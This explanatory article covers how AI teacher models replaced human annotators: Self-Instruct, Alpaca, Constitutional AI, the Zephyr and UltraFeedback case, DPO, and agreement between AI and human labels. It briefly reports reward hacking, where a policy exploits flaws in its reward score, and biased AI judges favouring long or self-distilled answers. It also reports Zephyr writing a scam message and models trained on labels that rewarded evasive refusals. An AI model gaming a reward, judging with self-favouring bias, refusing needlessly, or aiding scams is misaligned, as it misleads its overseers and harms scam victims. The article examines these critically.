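# AI teacher models in place of human annotators: synthetic training data, AI preference rankings and AI-judged evaluation

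## How AI teachers took over work done by human annotators

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a program that continues text. It becomes an assistant through further training on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of several answers is best. Until about 2022, people supplied nearly all of these examples and judgments. Developers have since handed much of the work to other language models. A model whose answers or judgments are used to train another model is a *teacher model*, and the model trained on them is the *student model*.

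An AI teacher model can replace people in writing prompts and answers, ranking answers, and evaluating the trained student model. A developer can use the same teacher for all three jobs, training the student on the teacher's answers, tuning it to the teacher's rankings, and then publishing the score the teacher gives it.

### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a *base model*, which has learned only to predict which word or fragment of a word comes next in a passage. It writes by repeating that step. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, as trained this way on a large collection of internet text. This training does not reward the model for doing what a user asks. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, it produced four more requests of the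 same kind, beginning with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation, since the prompt could easily come from a list of similar requests.

Base models often contain the relevant knowledge all the same. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) gives the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

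Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. One of the contractors' jobs was to write the reply that a good assistant should give to each of roughly 13,000 prompts. Some prompts were their own and others came from OpenAI's customers. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to reproduce those replies, using the same word-by-word prediction as its original training but on a much smaller and more carefully written body of text.

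Good example answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or politeness no single answer is correct. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the contractors also ranked the model's answers, between four and nine at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six *preference pairs* and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the question is who the president of South Africa is. The annotator preferred an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change to the answer "Jacob Zuma".

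The pairs train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The usual assumption is that the probability of an annotator preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then improves the assistant, called the *policy* at this stage. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score for drifting away from the fine-tuned model, because a policy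 trained too hard on an imperfect score learns to exploit its flaws. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A later method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The human annotators' work improved the model. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

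### Three roles for a model

*Synthetic data* is text that a model writes for training. Synthetic prompts and answers replace the contractors' demonstrations, and the student model learns from them by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Developers call this *distillation*, a term they commonly use for any training on a teacher's outputs. In the original, stricter sense, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word.

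In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), a model, rather than human contractors, ranks the answers. The rest of the procedure can stay the same.

The last role is evaluating models after training. An *AI judge* is any model that scores or compares answers, and developers use AI judges for both training and evaluation. In MT-Bench, a well-known example, an AI judge grades a set of test conversations. The result of an evaluation is often a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's.

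The effect of an AI teacher's mistake depends on the teacher's role. If an example answer contains a false statement, the student learns directly to repeat it. A mistaken ranking changes the reward, which may lead the policy to produce something no teacher wrote. A mistaken grade in evaluation doesn't change the student, but it misleads anyone who reads the score. If one model fills every role, the grader may share the teacher's blind spots, and the score cannot reveal them.

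Such overlap is normal practice. Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in January 2026 that Claude produces conversations, answers and rankings of possible answers, all of which can be used to train later versions.

### Synthetic instructions: Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, showed that the demonstration stage needs little human writing. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each an instruction with one worked example. At every step their program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two generated earlier by GPT-3, and GPT-3 continued the list with new ones. This made use of GPT-3's tendency to follow a request with more requests, which had spoiled the moon-landing answer. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. Filters removed instructions whose wording overlapped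 too much with existing ones, as well as obviously broken answers. The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples.

The data contained many errors. One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples were right in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score for overlap with reference answers on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. The first InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

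The teacher and student in this experiment were the same model, so the student can hardly have gained new knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly correct, and the data may have taught GPT-3 to answer and then stop. But when the researchers kept the instructions and had a newer InstructGPT model write better answers, the resulting student did 10% better in human ratings.

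*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) built on that last step. The Stanford group used text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers from the same 175 seed tasks. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small Meta base model, on this data. The data cost less than $500, or just under a cent per example, and the training run cost less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times.

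That famous tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges were the five student authors. With 179 comparisons, sampling error alone means the true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The prompts were single requests for things like emails and social media posts, where fluent writing counts for a lot. Outside the comparison, Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca seemed to invent facts even more often than its teacher, and it wrongly gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

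Alpaca still learned indirectly from paid human work, because its teacher model came from the InstructGPT line, which OpenAI had built using human feedback.

### Constitutional AI

Self-Instruct and Alpaca used AI models to write answers that human annotators would otherwise have written. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), published in December 2022, the same month as *Self-Instruct*, replaced much of the human ranking of answers with AI ranking and introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The Anthropic team wanted to train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, without using any human labels for harmfulness. Instead, they wrote a set of short principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

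The method has two stages. The first produces example answers by critique and revision, starting with a model trained on human feedback only to be helpful, so it complies with harmful requests. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app. The researchers' program then picks one of 16 principles at random and uses it to prompt the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply. The model writes a critique saying that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The program then prompts it to rewrite the reply, and the new answer advises against the break-in. This cycle runs four times for each prompt. The researchers then fine-tune a base model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it stays useful.

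Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference.

The second stage collects AI preferences. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model*, usually a base model, receives them as options A and B of a multiple-choice question, together with a principle such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers use the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to "A" and "B" as the label, so a close call is recorded as, for example, 55 to 45 rather than as a clear win. Training on these graded labels worked much better than training on all-or-nothing ones. The researchers then train a reward model on the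 labels and apply reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

A good deal of human input remained:

- the principles, and hand-written examples showing the models how to critique, revise and compare;
- 42,496 prompts in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke harmful answers, to which a model added another 140,335;
- 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, which went into the reward model beside 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness;
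- the crowdworkers who judged the finished models.

The paper's abstract calls the list of principles the only human oversight, but this is true only for harmlessness. Training for helpfulness still used RLHF.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models that had learned from human labels on both qualities, but the comparison was not quite even. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project in which annotators were asked only to choose the less harmful answer, and a flat refusal could meet that standard. The crowdworkers who tested the finished models were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues say the older labels probably rewarded evasiveness, so some of the AI labels' advantage may come from better instructions rather than from the use of an AI labeller.

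### What a label costs

AI labels are attractive largely because they are cheap. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs about $1 and can cost more than $10, while an AI label costs less than $0.01. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in *Constitutional AI* would cost between $180,000 and $1.8 million to label with people, and under $1,900 with a model. Lambert's AI figure assumes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. He expects the price gap to widen because human labour costs stay roughly flat while models offer more for the same money.

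AI labels are also faster to revise. If a developer changes its criteria for a good answer, human annotators need new instructions and weeks of new work. With AI labels, the developer edits a principle and reruns the labelling. Bai and colleagues list this among their reasons for using the method.

For some years, AI-generated labels were cheap but not good enough to be useful. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the book, Lambert says this changed with models as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He says weaker models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to produce or supervise training data, which is consistent with the error rate Wang and colleagues found in GPT-3's answers.

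### Noise and bias

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between the two sources is that human preference data has more noise and less bias than AI preference data. *Noise* means that two annotators, or one annotator on two days, give different verdicts on the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. *Bias* means error in a constant direction, such as a preference for longer answers regardless of their content.

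Collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. The expected squared error of an average over n independent labels is bias² + variance/n, so only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of nine annotators is then right about 90% of the time. But a judge that always favours longer answers will be wrong all nine times on any pair where the shorter answer is better. A reward model trained on such verdicts will learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy will learn to write them.

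A constant error at least has the advantage that a developer can find it and try to correct it at the source, and *Constitutional AI* provides some evidence of this. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

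The same paper is also evidence against the human half of the rule. The crowdworkers who rewarded evasive refusals erred in the same direction rather than at random, and the model trained on their judgments learned their bias. Ouyang and colleagues likewise caution that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values at large. A majority vote does not remove biases that annotators share because they have similar backgrounds and follow the same instructions.

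Lambert calls the rule colloquial and offers no measurements for it, so it is best treated as a hypothesis that experiments can test. If it holds, an AI judge should agree with its own earlier verdicts more often than people agree with each other. Its disagreements with people should follow a pattern, such as one based on length or tone, and student models should pick up that pattern no matter how many AI labels the developer adds.

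## Zephyr: a chat model trained without human annotation

Zephyr-7B is a chat model released in October 2023 by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to train it entirely on the output of other models, starting from Mistral 7B, a base model with seven billion parameters. GPT-3.5 had written the example conversations for supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4 had scored the answers that became preference pairs. The team hired no annotators for either job. A training run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. On MT-Bench, Zephyr outscored Llama2-Chat-70B, a Meta model ten times its size trained on a large amount of human feedback.

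Zephyr is a weak model by 2026 standards, but it is a useful case study because its makers published the data, code and settings. Some other researchers used these to trace its scores back to the examples it learned from, and they found mistakes.

### Example conversations from UltraChat

The example conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset of 1,468,352 dialogues introduced in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023). Two copies of ChatGPT wrote the dialogues, one producing the user's turns and the other the assistant's.

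This set-up produces bland conversations by default, so most of the work went into varying the opening lines. For questions about the world, ChatGPT listed 30 broad topics and 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It then wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each of those questions, for a total of 99,000 to 165,000. The researchers added questions about the 10,000 people, places and things that appear most often in Wikipedia. A second group of opening lines were requests for new writing in 20 genres, and a third were requests to summarise, translate or rewrite a passage from the web.

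The simulated user tended to start writing like an assistant when its prompt contained only the conversation so far. Ding and colleagues fixed this by adding instructions to adopt various user personalities, and they deleted excessive thank-yous afterwards.

The evidence for UltraChat's quality came largely from the same family of models that generated it. ChatGPT, which had written the training data, graded a LLaMA model trained on UltraChat, using questions that GPT-4 had mostly written. The model scored 9.02 out of 10, a very small lead over the best rival, Vicuna, which scored 8.96.

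Tunstall and colleagues first trained Mistral on all of UltraChat and disliked some of the resulting model's wording. They then corrected the capitalisation in the data and filtered the dialogues for helpfulness, which left about 200,000, or one in seven. People still controlled the quality of Zephyr's training data, by reading the model's replies and writing filters rather than by labelling individual examples.

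### Sixteen scores for every prompt

The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset released in 2023 and described in a 2024 conference paper by Cui, Yuan and colleagues. The dataset took 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and 10,000 from UltraChat. Others came from academic language tasks and from TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite a common misconception. People therefore wrote many of the prompts, even though no person ranked the answers.

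For each prompt, the researchers drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected an answer from each. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to Alpaca and deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If one family gave only good answers and another only bad ones, a student model could learn to prefer the first family's style. Including strong and weak members of each family makes style a less reliable guide to quality. Each answering model also received a randomly drawn principle, such as an instruction to be honest, to make the answers differ further.

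GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means expressing the right amount of confidence. Cui and colleagues expected the scores to be somewhat erratic and took four measures against this:

- **Decomposition.** GPT-4 gave four narrow ratings instead of one verdict on overall quality.
- **Standard.** For each quality, the prompt spelled out what every score from 1 to 5 means.
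- **Reference.** GPT-4 saw all four answers to a prompt together, so it could score them against one another.
- **Rationale.** It had to write a justification for each score.

These measures mostly address noise and do less about a constant preference. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a model may favour certain answer positions, lengths or styles. GPT-4 was also one of the 17 models in the pool, and four were drawn at random for each prompt, so it would have graded its own answer on about a quarter of the prompts.

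In a separate step, GPT-4 saw each answer on its own. It wrote a critique with advice on improving the answer and gave it one overall score, which later proved important.

### From scores to a preference pair

According to the Zephyr paper, the team averaged the four ratings of each answer and marked the answer with the highest mean as "chosen". They then picked one of the other three at random as "rejected". Suppose GPT-4 had scored four answers to a prompt like this:

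| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.25 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.25 |

Answer A is the chosen answer, and B, C and D each have a one-in-three chance of being the rejected one. If B is drawn, the student has to learn to prefer a very good answer to a good one. Tunstall and colleagues drew the rejected answer at random, instead of always using the worst one, to add variety and make the task harder.

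This step discards most of the information in the sixteen scores. The pair records that A beat B, but not by how much. A's half-point lead over B and its 2.5-point lead over D would give the same label. Standard DPO takes only a winner and a loser, so it cannot use graded labels like those in *Constitutional AI*.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss that lets DPO do without a separate reward model. They started from the goal of RLHF, a high reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The reference is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward r, the best possible policy π* has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer y to a prompt x by e^(r/β), then divides by a number Z(x)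 so that all the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Zephyr paper prints this formula without the first logarithm, but its training objective has the logarithms in the right places.

Z(x) would be hopelessly expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Luckily it depends only on the prompt. The standard model of preferences uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss for each pair, where y_w is the chosen answer, y_l is the rejected one and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z):

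loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each of the two inner logarithms is a *log-ratio*, which measures how much more or less likely the policy is to produce an answer than it was when training began. At the start, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

Zephyr used a β of 0.1. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for answer A and −1 for answer B. The policy now gives A about 7.4 times its original probability, and B about 0.37 times. The difference between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. The policy's implied probability that A is the better answer is σ(0.3), or about 0.574, up from 0.5 before training. The loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55.

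Further training raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. Each adjustment is scaled by a weight that reflects how wrong the policy still is about the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 at the point just described, and it approaches zero as the policy's preference for A over B grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

An implied probability of 90% requires a difference of about 22 between the log-ratios, which means the relative odds of the two answers change by a factor of more than three billion. Small shifts in the probability of each word can produce a change this large, because the probability of an answer is the product of hundreds of word probabilities.

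The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 would also give a loss of 0.55, even though the chosen answer would have become less likely than before. DPO therefore teaches the student to rank A above B, but doesn't ensure that it becomes more likely to write A.

Zephyr also wrote no answers during this stage. The training program only computed the probability Zephyr assigned to answers from other models. DPO therefore needs little compute, but the answers in the pairs may differ a lot from what Zephyr would write. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend narrowing this gap by first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers. Tunstall and colleagues instead used the UltraChat model as the reference.

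### The comparison with Llama2-Chat-70B

Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, and Llama2-Chat-70B scored 6.86. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of the older text-davinci-003, Llama2-Chat-70B did better, with a win rate of 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. The standard errors were about one point each, so that gap could be due to chance.

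Zephyr and Llama2-Chat-70B differ in their base model, example answers and training method as well as in the source of their feedback, so their MT-Bench scores alone don't show that AI feedback works better than human feedback. The base model seems to matter a great deal. Mistral-Instruct, the developer's own chat version of Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, almost the same as Llama2-Chat-70B. Most of what let a 7B model compete with a 70B one may already have been in Mistral 7B.

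Zephyr also scored lower than the larger model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of academic subjects, with 61.4 against 69.8. Tunstall and colleagues note that it was much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding.

### What each training stage contributed

The paper's ablation is better evidence about the method, because every version starts from Mistral 7B. An *ablation* removes or replaces parts of a procedure to see which matter. Each training stage in this ablation lasted one epoch, or one pass through its data.

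| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% (1.63) |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% (1.23) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the top UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.54% (1.44) |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% (1.22) |

DPO alone failed largely because the model did not learn the format of a conversation. In one sample, the model is asked what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place. It correctly answers second, but then keeps printing the markers that open new turns, with nothing between them. The model needed supervised fine-tuning to learn how to take a turn before training on preferences between answers could help much.

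The most informative row is the one with extra fine-tuning on the top answers, which a preference pair would mark as chosen. Imitating them made the model worse. Tunstall and colleagues write that this step had no impact, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 7.1 points, nearly four times the standard error of the drop. DPO on the same dataset caused no such drop and raised the MT-Bench score, so seeing better answers was not enough to explain DPO's benefit. The contrast with a rejected answer seems to have mattered, although the ablation does not rule out that imitating a mixture of 17 models' styles was itself harmful.

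The size of the benefit is less clear. DPO added 0.36 points on MT-Bench, for which the paper gives no margin of error. On AlpacaEval, it raised the score from 85.65% to 86.07%, a gain well within the standard error of either score. The paper nevertheless describes a large increase on both benchmarks.

The case is stronger for the released model, which had three epochs of DPO. Its AlpacaEval score of 90.6% is five points, or about three standard errors, above the score from supervised fine-tuning alone. But the team chose three epochs after comparing MT-Bench scores for different amounts of training, so the reported MT-Bench score of 7.34 is the best of several and probably overstates the model's performance a little.

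Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the DPO stage in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, applying Zephyr's settings and the UltraFeedback pairs to their Tülu 2 models, which they had built on Meta's Llama 2. Lambert worked on both this project and Zephyr, so this was not a fully independent check. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 73.9% to 85.1% for the 7B model and from 86.6% to 95.1% for the 70B model. On MT-Bench, the 70B model improved from 7.49 to 7.89, but the 7B model's score barely changed, from 6.30 to 6.27.

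At 7B, one epoch of DPO raised Zephyr's score on MT-Bench but hardly raised it on AlpacaEval, while three epochs raised Tülu 2's score on AlpacaEval but not on MT-Bench. Both benchmarks are meant to measure the quality of a chat model's answers, so a gain on only one of them is weak evidence of a general improvement.

Ivison and colleagues also tested the models on questions with fixed answers. DPO barely changed their scores for factual knowledge. Scores on a multilingual question-answering test fell sharply at the larger model sizes, from 53.6 to 35.8 for the 70B model, probably because the training data was mostly in English. Training on GPT-4's preferences seems to have changed the presentation of the student models' answers far more than their knowledge.

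### The judge and the length of answers

GPT-4 scored the data used to train Zephyr and also judged its answers on both chat benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They write that GPT-4 has a known bias towards models distilled from it and towards long answers that may be wrong.

When Ivison and colleagues ran AlpacaEval, Zephyr's answers averaged two and a half times the length of GPT-4's. The 7B Tülu 2 model with DPO wrote answers about half as long as Zephyr's and had nearly the same win rate, 85.1% against 86.3%. Length alone therefore did not determine the win rate, but Zephyr's may have depended on its longer answers.

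The same test shows how much a published win rate can depend on the judge. AlpacaEval did not fix a version of GPT-4 at the time, so Ivison and colleagues chose one and used it throughout. In their run, Zephyr's win rate was 86.3%, four points below the figure in its own paper, and Llama2-Chat-70B's was 94.5%. The gap between the two models grew from two points to eight.

One of the paper's samples shows why such answers are difficult to judge. A start-up spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. The model with supervised fine-tuning alone gives the total as $16,000. The model with DPO works through the years and correctly gets $12,000. Asked about a third year at half the second year's spending, it correctly finds $2,000, but its neat working then adds $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 to get $12,000 instead of $14,000. Tunstall and colleagues say they hand-picked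 this example to show that the model can follow mathematical instructions.

### No training or testing for safety

The Zephyr team aimed for helpfulness and did not evaluate safety. UltraFeedback would not have helped much with safety, since Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety-related conversations and none of their four ratings covers harm. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) points out that when a helpful answer is also unsafe, a single verdict per prompt has to favour one value over the other. When asked to write a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one that requests the victim's bank details and added a note that it was for educational purposes.

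Ivison and colleagues measured the problem with ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful statements about particular groups. A classifier labelled 64% of Zephyr's responses toxic, compared with 0% for the smallest Llama2-Chat model, which also has seven billion parameters.

Zephyr's problem more likely came from its base model or its example conversations than from the use of AI preferences. The 7B Tülu 2 model learned from the same UltraFeedback pairs, and its share of toxic outputs fell from 7% to 0.5% during DPO. The filters that made UltraChat more helpful may also have removed cautious replies, though the paper does not test this.

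### TruthfulQA questions in the training data

Besides the chat benchmarks, Tunstall and colleagues report results on four multiple-choice tests. Llama2-Chat-70B beat Zephyr on all of them except TruthfulQA, where Zephyr scored 57.4 and the larger model scored 44.9.

Zephyr had trained on the TruthfulQA questions, because Cui and colleagues had put every one of them into UltraFeedback. They searched their data for overlap with three benchmarks and removed 48 examples, but TruthfulQA was not one of the three. Their appendix advises anyone using the dataset to check it against their own tests first. Ivison and colleagues noticed the overlap and left TruthfulQA out of every comparison that involved a model trained on UltraFeedback.

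Information from TruthfulQA's reference answers may have leaked along with its questions. Cui and colleagues chose the benchmark partly because these answers make a response's honesty easier to judge, so GPT-4's preferences on its prompts may reflect them. Zephyr's training made three passes over those preferences.

The TruthfulQA prompts in Zephyr's training data, little more than 1% of the dataset, probably raised its TruthfulQA score, but the published figures are not enough to tell by how much. Mistral-Instruct scored 56.3, only about a point less than Zephyr, so the base model could account for most of Zephyr's lead over Llama2-Chat-70B. Testing Zephyr before and after DPO would help, as would retraining it without the TruthfulQA prompts. The paper reports neither, so Zephyr's score can't be used as evidence that AI feedback makes a model more truthful.

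### Bad answers with top scores

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found a different fault by reading the data. Its staff sorted UltraFeedback's chosen answers by score and saw that some of the highest-scoring ones were plainly bad. GPT-4 had written highly negative critiques of these answers, yet their overall score was 10, the maximum. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, traced the fault to about 2,000 suspect examples, and reported it to the makers of both UltraFeedback and Zephyr.

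The critiques of these answers were strongly negative, so GPT-4 had apparently judged them correctly and the error was in the recorded score. Two thousand examples would be about 3% of the prompts if each belonged to a different prompt. That share is modest, but the top-scoring answer always becomes the chosen one, so a bad answer with a false 10 is almost certain to win its pair. Tunstall and colleagues report that after one epoch of DPO their model ranked the training pairs with perfect accuracy, which means it had learned the mislabelled pairs too.

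The false scores also cast doubt on the paper's account of how the team made its pairs. The paper refers to the highest mean score, which suggests an average of the four ratings, but Argilla's *Introducing Notus* states that Zephyr used the overall score from the critique step. Argilla is very probably right, because it found the false 10s in Zephyr's own training pairs, and an average of ratings from 1 to 5 cannot be 10.

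If so, Zephyr missed much of the benefit of the precautions against erratic scoring. GPT-4 gave the overall score as a single broad judgement, without seeing the competing answers. Cui and colleagues had evidence that the type of rating matters. They trained one reward model on the four-part ratings and another on the overall scores, added the same human preference data to both, and tested them against human choices. The two models were about equally accurate on three datasets, but on the fourth, which neither had trained on, the model trained on four-part ratings was more accurate, at 65.2% compared with 62.0%.

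Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the four ratings and trained a new model, Notus-7B, on them. According to Argilla, Notus differs from Zephyr only in its preference data. The new data still had the TruthfulQA problem. In the talk *From GPU-poor to data-rich*, Argilla employee Berenstein (2024) admits that the company had overlooked benchmark material in its training set.

Switching from one kind of score to the other changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts, according to Argilla. Picking at random among four answers would have changed it for three-quarters. The false 10s account for only a small part of the changes. Some of the other changes must be between answers of similar quality, but GPT-4 was the annotator both times, and its choice of the best answer depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

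## How often AI labels agree with human labels

Argilla's rebuilt preference pairs showed that GPT-4's choice of the best answer can depend on how researchers ask for it, but they didn't show which answer people would have chosen. An agreement study gives the same answers to people and to a model and counts how often their verdicts match. It measures only the labels, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that a student model trained on them will perform well.

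### Extracting a label

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 models to label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. Each prompt contained instructions, a text and two candidate answers, and ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers then took the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one.

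Models often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers run each pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose the model gives answer X a probability of 0.7 when X comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The soft label for X is the average, 0.6. If the two probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2, the model would be responding to position alone, and the average of 0.5 would correctly show no preference.

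The reward model trains on the soft label, but Lee and colleagues measure agreement with a single choice. They take whichever response the AI favored, whether by 51% or 99%, and check whether the human annotator chose the same one.

### Accuracy by task, prompt and model size

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness, with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. These are some of the results for the largest PaLM 2 model, where guessing would score 50%:

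| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short instructions, reasoning before the verdict | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Short instructions, two worked examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions, reasoning before the verdict | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |

The best prompt for each task beat the short instructions by less than three points. Adding more help could even lower accuracy, which fell to 69.8% on summaries with detailed instructions and eight worked examples. Model size mattered far more. On summaries, the largest model scored 78.0%, the next size down 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%.

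Lee and colleagues compare their 78% agreement rate with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other 73–77% of the time on this summary dataset. The comparison favours the model because the summary test included only pairs on which the annotator had expressed high confidence, and a second labeller, human or AI, is more likely to agree on those. The helpfulness and harmlessness tests had no such filter, which may partly explain their lower scores.

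All these scores also treat one person's verdict as the correct answer, so they don't show whether the model or the person was wrong when the two disagree.

### GPT-4 and three annotators on 400 pairs

Cui and colleagues drew 100 pairs from each of four sources, UltraFeedback and three chat test sets. Three student annotators independently marked each pair as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 matched an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, while the annotators matched one another 56.1% of the time.

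Some of this agreement is luck. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If all three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 33%, which gives a κ of about 0.40 between GPT-4 and an individual annotator and about 0.34 between two annotators. The true values are probably a little lower, because ties were less common than wins. If 15% of verdicts were ties and the rest were split evenly between the other two verdicts, chance agreement would be 38%, and the κ values would fall to 0.35 and 0.29.

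Correcting for chance agreement can change how strong a result looks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, cites a study with 80% raw agreement but a κ of only 0.59, because one rating was much more common than the others. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench excludes ties, so chance agreement there is about 50% and the figure can't be compared directly with Cui and colleagues' 59.7%.

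GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of the three annotators more often, 68.6% of the time (κ of about 0.53). Cui and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 reflects collective preferences better than individual ones. But a majority vote is easier for any reasonable labeller to match, because voting removes some of the individual annotators' mistakes. Comparing the 68.6% with the 56.1% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better annotator.

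*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that measured agreement depends heavily on which human scores the AI judges are compared with. On a test of answers in Indian languages, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.418 with those of individual raters, below the 0.474 between two raters. When the researchers compared the judges with the average of three raters instead, the correlation rose to 0.519, which made the judges appear better than human raters.

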